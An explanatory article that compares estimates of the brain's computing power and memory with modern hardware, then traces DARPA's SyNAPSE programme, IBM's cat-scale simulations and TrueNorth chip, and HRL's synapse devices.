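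An emulation has to copy a brain's inner workings, whereas AI only has to do the same tasks, so the higher rows may be a poor guide to how much computing AI needs. Carlsmith gives the example of an engineer who doesn't understand the V100, a data-centre graphics chip, and estimates its computing power by counting its parts. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second, so one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real speed is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Anyone who counts synapses could be making the same mistake, particularly if the brain uses many unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity.

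### The case for 10^21

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that the brain does at least 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about ten million times the classic figure. He assumed only about 10 trillion synapses, a tenth of the usual minimum, so his total works out to roughly 100 million FLOP/s per synapse, compared with between 0.1 and 100 from Carlsmith's inputs.

Most of the difference comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which strengthen the signals in neighbouring branches, but simple models treat them as passive wires that carry signals to the cell body. Dettmers therefore models each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images. It applies a filter, a small grid of numbers, to different parts of its input.

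His filters cover space and time. For a granule cell, the most common neuron in the cerebellum, he multiplies 4 dendrites by 3 branches and 5 time steps to get a filter of 60 numbers. For a Purkinje cell, a much larger cerebellar neuron with about 100,000 synapses, the filter has 10 × 1,000 × 5, or 50,000, numbers. He chose five time steps because people take about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. Nearly all of his total comes from the cerebellum.

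Dettmers calls the result a lower bound because he leaves out many other processes, including gene regulation, protein signalling and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Carlsmith considered several of these and doubts that they add much. Most are slower than spikes or affect whole groups of cells at once, and glia use far less energy than neurons.

Work by Beniaguev and colleagues in 2020 gives some independent support for a figure this high. They trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed seven layers, and by Carlsmith's calculation it uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But the researchers acknowledged that a smaller network might do the job. Also, the computing needed to predict a system can exceed the computing the system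 can do, as when forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes.

The main counterargument comes from Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the study and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Because dendrites form a tree, each input feeds into only one branch, which limits how much extra computing the branches can add. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and each addition takes one FLOP and each more complex step takes ten, the neuron needs 1,010 FLOPs without dendrites. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own complex step, raises this to 1,120, or 11 percent more. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

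This argument is weakened by its assumption that the computer already processes every input at every time step. If the computer processes inputs only when spikes arrive, calculating 100 or 1,000 branches at every step could raise the total by a similar factor. For Carlsmith's simplest model of a synapse, the result would be between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Dendrites could therefore put the brain well above 100 teraflops, but even the top of that range is a thousandth of Dettmers' estimate.

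The dependence on the cerebellum is another weakness. The cerebellum has about 80 percent of the brain's neurons but accounts for about 10 percent of its mass and less than 10 percent of its energy use. A few people have no cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence, although other researchers dispute this. Carlsmith would still include the cerebellum, since tasks such as surgery or calligraphy probably depend on it.

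### Estimates from communication and energy

AI Impacts compared communication within brains and computers using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark that measures how fast a computer follows the links in a large network. In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, multiplied 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1–2 spikes a second to get between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The Sequoia supercomputer held the record at the time, with 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so by this measure the brain was between roughly equal to Sequoia and 30 times as fast.

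To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at a few computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every teraflop. At that ratio, the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at least 100 times the classic figure. But the inputs are the same synapses and spikes as before, so the higher answer comes from the conversion, which amounts to nearly 600 FLOPs per spike. This ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers, and a brain might have a very different balance.

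The brain's energy use puts an upper limit on how much computing it can do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit requires a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this minimum and got a ceiling of about 10^22 irreversible operations a second. The brain could come close to that only if it were almost perfectly efficient, but Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that neurons and synapses use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy per bit. If one bit counts as one operation, the ceiling falls to between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, about the same range as the synapse count gives.

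Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. These are his personal judgments. He suspects that the experts he spoke to leaned towards lower requirements than the field as a whole. On the other hand, most of his evidence concerns how much computing would be enough, not the minimum needed, and a clever program might need less than any of these methods suggest.

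### A home computer lacks the memory

Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits per number would be precise enough. At that precision, an RTX 5090 has a peak speed of about 840 trillion operations a second, close to his central estimate for the brain. A home computer might therefore already match a brain in arithmetic, though it falls far short on memory.

Moravec assumed that each synapse stores about one byte, so 10^14 synapses need 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for about one synapse in 3,000. Even if the card could hold them all, its memory bandwidth of 1.792 terabytes a second would be too low:

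100 terabytes ÷ 1.792 terabytes a second = 56 seconds

The card would need about one second to do one addition per synapse at its single-precision peak. It would therefore spend 98 percent of its time waiting for data.

A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would run about 56,000 times slower than a brain. Reading only the synapses that receive a spike would be faster. At 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the card would read 10 to 100 terabytes for each second of brain activity. This would take 6 to 56 seconds, even if the program stored each neuron's synapses together so that the card could read them efficiently.

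One byte per synapse may also be too little. Experiments suggest that a synapse's strength holds about five bits or less, but a simulation must also record which neurons the synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes, unless the computer can recalculate the wiring from a rule. Storing the synapses in Izhikevich's large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

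Moravec considered memory as well as speed. He observed that computers had long had about one megabyte for every MIPS, and his estimates for the brain fit the same ratio, at 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS. A machine with that ratio takes about a second to work through its memory once. He expected memory and speed to keep growing together because buyers would want both. But he noted that video processors had much less memory for their speed, and home computers reached 10^14 FLOP/s using this kind of hardware.

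It would take 3,125 RTX 5090s to hold 100 terabytes, enough to store a brain's synapses. Together they could draw 1.8 megawatts and would have a single-precision peak of 3.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is above the top of Carlsmith's range and far more than most estimates require. Memory is therefore a much tighter limit than speed for a network of this size, and a claim that a 100-teraflop PC matches the brain doesn't account for memory.

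A program with human abilities might need far fewer than 10^14 stored numbers. If so, the shortage would matter less, but the brain's synapse count would also be a poor guide to how much arithmetic the program needs.

### Has hardware matched the brain at the brain's cost?

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defined human-level hardware as machines that do as many computations a second as a brain at no greater cost. It gave a 30 percent chance that such hardware already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would come later.

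The brain's cost is again a worker's wage, this time $100 an hour, or $2.6 million over three years of non-stop work. Dividing the communication-based estimate of the brain's speed by this price gives a threshold of between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar. AI Impacts put cheap hardware in 2017 at between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10, improving by 16 to 78 percent a year. The time until hardware crosses the threshold is

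T = log(H/C) ÷ log(R)

where H is the threshold, C is current performance per dollar and R is one plus the yearly growth rate. At the slowest growth rate, T runs from –14 years, meaning that hardware passed the threshold long ago, to 41 years. Calculations with full probability distributions gave a 20 to 40 percent chance that it had already happened, and the published 30 percent reflects these.

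At its late-2026 price of about $6,600, an RTX 5090 delivers 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, above the bottom of the threshold range but well below the top. $2.6 million would buy 394 of them, with a combined peak of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Together they would have less than 13 terabytes of memory, about an eighth of what Moravec's figure requires, and the price excludes electricity and the rest of the computers.

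The choice of brain estimate matters more than recent price changes. With Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the threshold falls to about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar, below nearly all of the 2017 range. With Dettmers' figure, it rises to about 4 × 10^14, about 26,000 times the RTX 5090's FLOP/s per dollar.

### A matching speed does not supply the algorithm

A computer with enough speed and memory would still need a program. The best evidence that this is a separate problem comes from *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of its connections since 1986, and running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would take less than 10^9 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what a gaming card can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and he did not think computing power was the main obstacle.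 The map does not show the strength of each synapse or how each neuron responds to its inputs.

Better measurements alone might not be enough. In 2017 Jonas and Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Although they could observe and change any part of it, the methods revealed patterns in its activity but not how it processes information. The human brain is far more complicated, and researchers can record from only a small share of its neurons at once.

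Machine learning offers a way round this, because training can produce a program that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training takes far more computing than running the finished program. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. If training a brain-like program took a billion times as much computing as running it for one second, a machine just fast enough to run it would need 32 years to train it. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results. Such a computer would finish the same training in 12 days.

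## What did the SyNAPSE programme set out to build, and what did it deliver?

SyNAPSE set out to develop brain-like machines that could eventually have as many synapses as a human brain. It delivered a low-power chip with a million model neurons, which IBM unveiled in 2014. The largest system IBM built from these chips had 64 million neurons. The long-term goal was ten billion neurons and about six thousand times as many synapses as that system had.

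### What DARPA asked for

DARPA issued its call for proposals in April 2008. According to extracts in Modha's *SyNAPSE* (2008), DARPA argued that programmable computers were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. It blamed both the hardware and the need for people to write the algorithms. It wanted machines, built with technology "scalable to biological levels", that would learn the useful features of their surroundings by themselves.

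The call asked for work in hardware, architecture, simulation and environment, the last meaning virtual worlds for training and testing the machines. Modha's *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* (2008) reports that DARPA refused to fund research that would mainly produce "evolutionary improvements" to existing technology. The military wanted machines that could cope with changing conditions. R&D World's *Learn, adapt, respond* (2011) contrasts soldiers, who can draw on their training in a new situation, with unmanned systems that can only follow their programming.

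Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM and Narayan Srinivasa's team at HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, did most of the work. HRL's contract came first, on 7 October 2008, with a ceiling of $16.2 million, according to SAM Daily's *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008).

IBM made the two-litre, one-kilowatt machine with ten billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses its own long-term goal, according to the press release in HotHardware's *IBM Unveils Cognitive Computing Chips* (2011). Two litres is about the volume of a brain, and a kilowatt is 50 times the power a brain uses. Modha thought DARPA had probably taken the synapse count from two textbook estimates for the human brain, 60 trillion and 240 trillion. The neuron count is a tenth of the usual estimate for the human brain.

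HRL's target was about 100 million neurons and one trillion synapses, according to Srinivasa in Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008). Both numbers are a hundredth of IBM's.

IBM also described its mission in terms of ability. In a release that Nanowerk reprinted as *IBM gets DARPA funding for building revolutionary computer modeled after the brain*, it said its mission was to build compact computers that "approach mammalian-scale intelligence". IBM set no date for any of this. When Modha discussed how soon the project might succeed, he called the end goal inevitable but unpredictable.

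### Four phases of funding

DARPA paid for the work in phases, each with its own targets. IBM's awards were:

| Phase | Start | Award to IBM's team | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Late 2008 | $4.9 million | Make tiny artificial synapses and study the brain's basic circuits |
| 1 | 2009 | $16.1 million | Run large simulations and build prototype circuits |
| 2 | 2011 | About $21 million | Develop the prototypes into a larger chip design |
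| 3 | 2013 | About $12 million | Complete a million-neuron chip and its software |

IBM put the total at about $53 million in *IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain* (2013), slightly less than the sum of the rounded awards. HRL's team received $5.9 million, $10.7 million and $17.9 million for the first three phases.

IBM's partners changed as the work moved from neuroscience to chip design. The first were five universities: Stanford, Cornell, Columbia, Wisconsin–Madison and California–Merced. The Merced group worked on the virtual environments, according to UC Merced's *Researchers Assist IBM in Cognitive Computer Chip Design* (2011). By 2013 IBM named only Cornell, which had helped design the circuits, and the company iniLabs.

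### Simulations on supercomputers

IBM's team simulated brain tissue before and during the programme. It wanted to study how large networks of neurons behave and to test chip designs before paying to manufacture them. All the simulations ran on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. The figures for the first four simulations come from Modha (2009), and those for the two in 2012 come from Modha.

| Date | Machine | Processor cores | Memory (terabytes) | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time |
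|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Blue Gene/L | 4,096 | 1 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 |
| April 2007 | Blue Gene/L | 32,768 | 8 | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 |
| March 2009 | Blue Gene/P | 32,768 | 32 | 200 million | 2 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| November 2009 | Dawn (Blue Gene/P) | 147,456 | 144 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 100–1,000 |
| April 2012 | Blue Gene/Q | 262,144 | 256 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 |
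| October 2012 | Sequoia (Blue Gene/Q) | 1,572,864 | 1,500 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 |

The size of each run closely followed the machine's memory. All six runs had between 11 and 20 bytes of memory per synapse, although the last two simulated something quite different from the first four. A team with a supercomputer could therefore simulate a larger network as soon as it had more memory, and accept whatever speed resulted.

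The fourth run is the "cat-scale" simulation, which IBM announced on 18 November 2009. Its network had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cerebral cortex. Modha also gives a version with 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, because the team used more than one set of biological measurements to set the number of synapses per neuron.

Each model neuron fired spikes in response to its inputs and adapted its firing rate. The synapses imitated four of the main types found in the cortex, and learning rules could change their strengths. The connections followed statistics from a detailed study of the cat's cortex, and the program modelled the delays in signals travelling between neurons. It updated the network in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, ten times finer than in the 2006 and 2007 runs, which is one reason it ran so much slower.

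The model's main omission was the shape of the neuron. It treated each neuron as a single point, so inputs could not interact in the dendrites. It also left out most of the ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge in and out of a cell. On a larger scale, the simulated cortex had no distinct visual or motor areas and no long-range wiring between them. The team was still working on both.

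The researchers tested the network by feeding in a pattern shaped like the IBM logo. Activity moved through the model's layers much as experimenters had seen it move through real brains. In other runs the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a brain does during sleep. Modha stressed that the network was not learning to recognise the logo. The results were evidence that a simplified network could reproduce some large-scale patterns of brain activity, but not that it had a cat's abilities, because it had no task to perform.

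Modha used the run to forecast when a human-scale simulation would be possible. The larger version covered about 4.5 percent of the human cortex, and ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine with a speed of 0.5 petaflops. A whole cortex is about 22 times larger, so running it in real time would take

0.5 petaflops × 22 × 83 ≈ 900 petaflops

which he rounded up to more than 1 exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s), with 4,000 terabytes of memory. That is 10,000 times the classic 100 teraflops, and the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating individual spiking neurons. Extending the trend in supercomputer speeds, Modha thought a suitable machine might exist in 2019. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022.

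### Markram's objection to the cat claim

Five days after the announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson. He also sent it to many reporters, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Markram led Blue Brain, a Swiss project simulating a slice of rat brain in much greater detail.

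Markram called the announcement a hoax and said the simulation did not come close to the complexity of even an ant's brain, eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reported. His main scientific objection was to the point neurons, which he said left out 99.999 percent of the brain, including the branches and the detailed ion channels. He also dismissed the synapses as "totally trivial", according to Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). In a letter quoted in Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009), he wrote that the simulation was no technical achievement because any cluster of parallel computers could do the same.

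Markram was right that the neurons were very simple, as Modha's own description confirms. But the 99.999 percent figure is rhetoric rather than a measurement, and synapses that change over time and come in four types are not trivial. The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in high-performance computing, so the judges evidently thought the computing was hard to do, but the prize did not assess whether the model was good neuroscience.

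Modha had conceded part of Markram's point before the announcement. Alongside Markram's letter, Kurzweil Library quotes Modha as saying that the simulation was "really not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function". The comparison with a cat referred to the number of neurons and synapses, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) explained. That distinction was easy to miss, especially since the paper was titled *The Cat is Out of the Bag*. The following year, Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* described the simulation as a program that "simulated a cat brain".

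Markram was also a competitor. In 2009 he had said that a human brain could be built within ten years, and his project depended on the view that the biological detail matters. Nobody knew then, or knows now, how much of that detail thinking requires. The cat-scale run could not settle the question because its network performed no task that could be used to test whether simple neurons are good enough.

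### The Sequoia run simulated chips

The 2012 simulation on Sequoia met the long-term target of 100 trillion synapses, but only in software. It had 137 trillion synapses, more than some estimates for the human brain, and 530 billion neurons, about five times the usual estimate. Simulating one second of activity took about 26 minutes.

These numbers make the run look much closer to a human brain than it was. It used a new program, Compass, to simulate 2.084 billion "neurosynaptic cores", the building blocks of IBM's planned chip. Each core had 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses, so a neuron had about 256 synapses, compared with up to 10,000 in the cat-scale model. The team arranged the cores into 77 regions and based the wiring between them on the brain of a macaque monkey. Modha said that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain, and that the model neurons and synapses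 were abstractions chosen for engineering reasons.

Compass was mainly useful as an engineering tool. IBM's circuits were digital and behaved exactly as the software predicted, so engineers could use Compass to check the chip's design for errors, estimate its power use and write programs for it before it existed. The team also used Compass to try out character recognition, robot navigation and other applications. The Sequoia run showed that Compass could handle a network of the size DARPA had in mind, but it did not test whether such a network would do anything intelligent.

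### From 256 neurons to 64 million

IBM's researchers spent the first couple of years on neuroscience and simulations, then began building two prototype chips in 2010, according to EDACafe (2019). IBM unveiled them in August 2011. Each had a single core with 256 neurons, fewer than the 302 in the worm *C. elegans*. Modha himself called the design "worm-scale" in Scientific American's *What's New Inside IBM's Cognitive Computing Chip?*

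The two cores differed in how they learned. One had 262,144 programmable synapses, which did not change while the chip was running. To make it recognise handwritten digits, the team trained a network on an ordinary computer and copied the resulting connection strengths to the chip. The other had 65,536 one-bit synapses and could learn by itself, adjusting each synapse according to the relative timing of the spikes on either side, a rule known as spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Modha (2011) reports that the learning core could classify patterns and recall stored ones. In a later paper, which Modha summarises, the team used the programmable design to play the video game Pong and drive a robot in a virtual world.

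Both prototypes used standard transistors and memory. In 2008 IBM had planned to focus on new nanoscale devices that would act as synapses, but the chips it built did not include any.

A chip this different also needed new software. In 2013 IBM introduced a programming language based on "corelets", reusable blocks that each describe a small network of cores and hide its inner workings. A programmer can connect corelets into larger programs without planning every neuron. IBM's researchers wrote more than 150 corelets in less than a year, according to *IBM creates new foundation to program SyNAPSE chips inspired by human brain*.

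TrueNorth followed on 7 August 2014. It has a million neurons, 256 million synapses and 4,096 cores, up from one core per chip three years earlier. Samsung manufactured it with a process normally used for mobile devices. With 5.4 billion transistors, it was one of the largest chips anyone had made, yet it used only 70 milliwatts in real-time operation, according to IBM (2014).

Modha (2014) wrote in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that TrueNorth met DARPA's target for a processor with a million neurons. In 2009 he had compared the cat-scale simulation to 1,000 future chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. TrueNorth had as many neurons as one of those chips but only about one-fortieth of the synapses. Since a brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, the neuron count makes the chip look closer to the original plan than it was.

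TrueNorth also could not change its own synapses, as the learning core could. IBM hoped to build on the earlier prototype in future systems that would adapt to the real world.

Engineers can connect TrueNorth chips directly, side by side. IBM showed a 16-chip system in 2014, with 16 million neurons and four billion synapses. A 64-chip system, NS16e-4, followed, with 64 million neurons and about 16 billion synapses. IBM considered it the largest neurosynaptic computer ever built, according to Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*. The same article describes TrueNorth as an "inference engine", meaning hardware for running networks that are already trained.

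US defence agencies kept funding IBM's work after SyNAPSE. In *About Me*, Modha puts the total since 2008 at more than $225 million, including money for NorthPole, a later chip of a different design. SyNAPSE's $53 million was less than a quarter of that total.

### HRL worked on the synapses themselves

HRL stayed closer to DARPA's request for new kinds of devices. It aimed to build an analog chip, in which electrical quantities can vary continuously instead of being limited to ones and zeros.

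In the first phase the team made a nanoscale device that could act as a synapse. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers to Build Brain-Like Microcircuitry* (2009) reported that the device allowed a density of 10 billion synapses per square centimetre and lasted for more than 100 million cycles. That density is more than 100 times what TrueNorth achieved five years later, but HRL was describing single components, whereas TrueNorth was a working chip.

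Srinivasa's claim about endurance is harder to interpret. He said the device could last five to seven years at an average of 10 operations a second. At that rate, it would reach the stated minimum of 100 million cycles in 116 days and about 1.6 billion cycles in five years. His figure therefore requires either that the device lasts much longer than the minimum or that a synapse changes far less often than it operates.

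In the second phase, HRL built an array of memristors, which are components whose resistance can be changed. The array could store analog values and worked with ordinary silicon circuits. HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Develop Neuromorphic Chip for Intelligent Machines in DARPA’s SyNAPSE Programs* describes it as the first of its kind. The team also wrote software models of spiking neurons that could respond to colours and the orientation of edges, or find their way around a two-dimensional space.

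In mid-2011 a fully integrated chip was still a plan for the third phase. By then HRL had shown that dense artificial synapses were possible, while IBM had working cores that used well-understood parts. Using those parts made it much easier for IBM to reach a million neurons by 2014, but it meant giving up the dense synapses that a two-litre machine with brain-like connections would probably need.

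### Goals and results

| Stated goal | Result |
|---|---|
| A chip with a million neurons | IBM delivered it in 2014 |
| Ten billion neurons in one system | 64 million, about 160 times too few |
| 100 trillion synapses in one system | About 16 billion, roughly 6,000 times too few |
| One kilowatt and two litres for the full system | IBM built no system of that size, but each chip used only 70 milliwatts |
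| Simulation at the scale of the goal | Sequoia simulated 137 trillion synapses, 1,542 times slower than real time |
| New nanoscale synapses | HRL made devices and a memristor array, while IBM used ordinary memory |
| Machines that learn from their surroundings | One 256-neuron prototype could learn, but TrueNorth could not |
| Mammalian-scale intelligence | The chips did narrow tasks such as pattern recognition |

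The programme itself aimed to build the million-neuron chip. The brain-sized system was a long-term aim with no deadline, so it would be unfair to call SyNAPSE a failure for not building it. But anyone who expected the programme to produce a ten-billion-neuron system was badly wrong.

DARPA's stated aim had also become more modest by 2014. The original call was for a new path to "useful, intelligent machines", but DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) describes the programme as an effort to perform difficult perception and control tasks with much less energy. It suggests using the chip in drones, ground robots and remote sensors, where heavy batteries are a problem, and as a tool for neuroscientists.

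DARPA reported that the chip used about a hundredth of the energy of the best conventional systems on pattern-recognition benchmarks. That improvement covers only a small part of the million- to billionfold gap that DARPA described in 2008, but the earlier figure referred to complex real-world environments, where performance is much harder to measure than on a benchmark.

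## How does the TrueNorth chip work, and how far was it from a brain?

Each of TrueNorth's 4,096 cores has 256 model neurons and the memory for their connections, and the cores communicate by sending one-bit spikes. Reaching the ten billion neurons in IBM's brain-scale goal would take about 10,000 chips and 700 watts, within the one-kilowatt target. But the goal also included 100 trillion synapses, which would take about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts.

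### One spike's path through the chip

A spike enters a core on one of 256 input lines. The lines cross the core's 256 neurons in a grid, with a synapse at each of the 65,536 crossings. Each synapse is a single bit of memory, on or off, and the spike affects every neuron whose synapse on that line is on.

The chip works in steps of one millisecond, called ticks. An outside signal starts each tick and prompts every core to process the spikes that are due, according to slides from Berkeley Lab (2017). Between ticks, no shared clock paces the circuits, and cores pass spikes to one another whenever the sender and receiver are both ready.

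An on/off synapse can't store a strength, so each neuron has a small table of four weights, which are whole numbers from –255 to 255. Each input line belongs to one of four types, and the type determines which weight the neuron uses. The same spike can therefore add 30 to one neuron and subtract 5 from another, but each neuron must give the same weight to all its active synapses on lines of the same type.

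This arrangement saves a lot of memory. Storing a separate nine-bit weight for every synapse would take about 74 kilobytes per core, but each core has only about 13 kilobytes in total. The University of Utah's *Spiking Networks Architecture* puts this at 410 bits per neuron. The neuron's synapses take up 256 of those bits, and the rest hold its weights, threshold, destination and other settings.

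One circuit in each core updates all 256 neurons in turn, as Rajendran, Sebastian and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications*, explain. Sharing the circuit saves space, and electronics are fast enough to get through all the neurons within a tick. Diehl, Pedroni and colleagues (2016), in *TrueHappiness*, give a simplified version of the calculation, which for a single neuron is:

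V(t) = V(t – 1) + Σ A_i(t) × w_i × s_i + λ

- V(t) is the neuron's stored value at tick t.
- A_i(t) is 1 if a spike has arrived on input line i, and 0 otherwise.
- w_i is 1 if the synapse on that line is on, and 0 if it is off.
- s_i is the weight that the neuron's table gives for that type of line.
- λ is the leak, a fixed amount that the neuron gains or loses at every tick.

If V(t) reaches the neuron's threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets its stored value.

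For example, suppose a neuron has a stored value of 20, a leak of –2 and a threshold of 40, and spikes arrive on three of its input lines.

| Input line | Type | Synapse | Effect on the stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | On | +30 |
| 80 | 2 | On | +12 |
| 200 | 3 | On | –15 |

The new value is 20 + 30 + 12 – 15 – 2 = 45, so the neuron fires. Depending on its settings, it then either returns to 0 or subtracts the threshold and keeps the remaining 5. If the synapse on line 80 were off, the total would be 33 and the neuron would not fire. It would start the next tick at 33, so later spikes could still push it over the threshold.

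The core only adds and subtracts. It doesn't need to multiply because a spike is either present or absent. The 253 silent lines in this example contribute nothing.

The new spike then travels to another core, or back to an input line on its own core. It moves along the 64-by-64 grid of cores, first horizontally and then vertically. It carries a four-bit number that tells the receiving core which tick to process it in, so a programmer can delay it by up to 15 milliseconds. When it arrives, it can affect as many as 256 neurons, so the chip doesn't have to send each one a separate message.

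Each TrueNorth neuron can send its spikes to only one input line on one core. If a network needs the same signal on two cores, the programmer has to set up a second neuron as an exact copy of the first. Real networks use many of the chip's million neurons as copies, which leaves fewer for distinct computations.

### Why synaptic operations are not FLOPs

In its first demonstration, TrueNorth detected and classified objects in video at 30 frames a second using 63 milliwatts, close to its usual 70, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, the 2014 paper that introduced the chip.

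IBM said the chip performed 46 billion synaptic operations a second per watt, where one operation is the processing of one spike at one synapse. At 70 milliwatts, this comes to about 3.2 billion operations a second. If every input line received a spike at every tick and every synapse were on, the total would be 268 billion. TrueNorth uses so little power partly because most of it is idle at any moment. *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* also credits the short distance between memory and computing circuits, and transistors that leak little current.

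For several reasons, the 46 billion can't be meaningfully compared with a graphics card's FLOP/s per watt. The RTX 5090 has a single-precision peak of about 180 billion FLOP/s per watt, but that doesn't mean it is four times as efficient as TrueNorth.

A synaptic operation adds a whole number of at most nine bits, while a single-precision FLOP works on 32-bit numbers with fractional parts. TrueNorth's operation count includes only spikes that arrive, whereas a graphics card's FLOP count includes every multiplication, even by zero.

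A spike also carries much less information than a number. If a neuron represents a value between 0 and 255 by how often it fires, it needs 255 ticks, or about a quarter of a second, to express the full range. A graphics card handles the same value in one operation. Other ways of coding information need fewer spikes, so there is no fixed conversion rate between spikes and graphics card operations.

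TrueNorth's efficiency depends on what it is running. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) lists a peak of 58 billion synaptic operations a second and an efficiency of 400 billion per watt, nearly nine times IBM's usual figure. A chip leaks some power even when idle, and a busier network spreads that power over more operations. The only fair way to compare machines is by the energy each needs to do the same task equally well.

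### The distance to IBM's brain-scale goal

The number of chips IBM's two-litre, one-kilowatt machine would need depends on whether it has to meet the neuron target or the synapse target.

| | Goal | One chip | Chips needed | Power at 70 milliwatts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10 billion | 1 million | 10,000 | 700 watts |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | 256 million | About 390,000 | About 27 kilowatts |

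A machine with enough TrueNorth chips to reach IBM's goal for neurons would meet the power target, but one with enough chips to reach the goal for synapses would use about 27 times the target power. It would need so many chips because TrueNorth has only 256 synapses per neuron, while IBM's goal implies 10,000. The machine would therefore have 390 billion neurons, 39 times as many as IBM wanted.

These calculations count only the chips' own power. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* gives about one watt for a board of 16 chips, which agrees with 70 milliwatts each. But in 2014, Modha expected IBM's planned full rack of 4,096 chips, with a trillion synapses, to use about 4 kilowatts, or roughly one watt per chip. He didn't explain the difference, though a large machine also needs power for cooling, communication and converting its electricity supply. At one watt per chip, enough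 chips for the ten billion neurons would use 10 kilowatts, and enough for the 100 trillion synapses would use about 400 kilowatts.

The two-litre limit is even harder to meet. TrueNorth's power density of about 20 milliwatts per square centimetre implies a chip area of around 3.5 square centimetres. To fit 390,000 such chips into two litres, each could be only about 15 micrometres thick, much thinner than a sheet of paper. With 10,000 chips, each could be about 0.6 millimetres thick, so bare chips might just fit, but with no room for packaging, wiring or cooling.

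Adding chips also would not give each neuron more inputs. A TrueNorth neuron can receive signals from at most 256 input lines, while a neuron in the brain has thousands of synapses. Engineers could split 10,000 inputs among 40 neurons and have another neuron combine the results. But each of the 40 would pass on only spikes, not the exact total of its inputs, so the group would not behave like one large neuron.

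The chip still needed far less power than simulation. Modha estimated that a conventional supercomputer would need 12 gigawatts to run IBM's simulation of 100 trillion synapses in real time. The 27 kilowatts that TrueNorth chips would need is about 400,000 times less. The comparison favours IBM because the supercomputer has to simulate TrueNorth's own kind of core, which the chip runs directly. A human brain uses about 20 watts, less than a thousandth of what the chips would need, and its neurons and synapses are much more complex.

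### Networks trained on other hardware

TrueNorth cannot learn, because it has no circuits for changing its synapses while it runs. Its synapses can only be on or off, so they also don't suit the usual way of training a neural network, which makes many tiny adjustments to the strength of each connection. Engineers therefore train networks on graphics cards and convert them for the chip.

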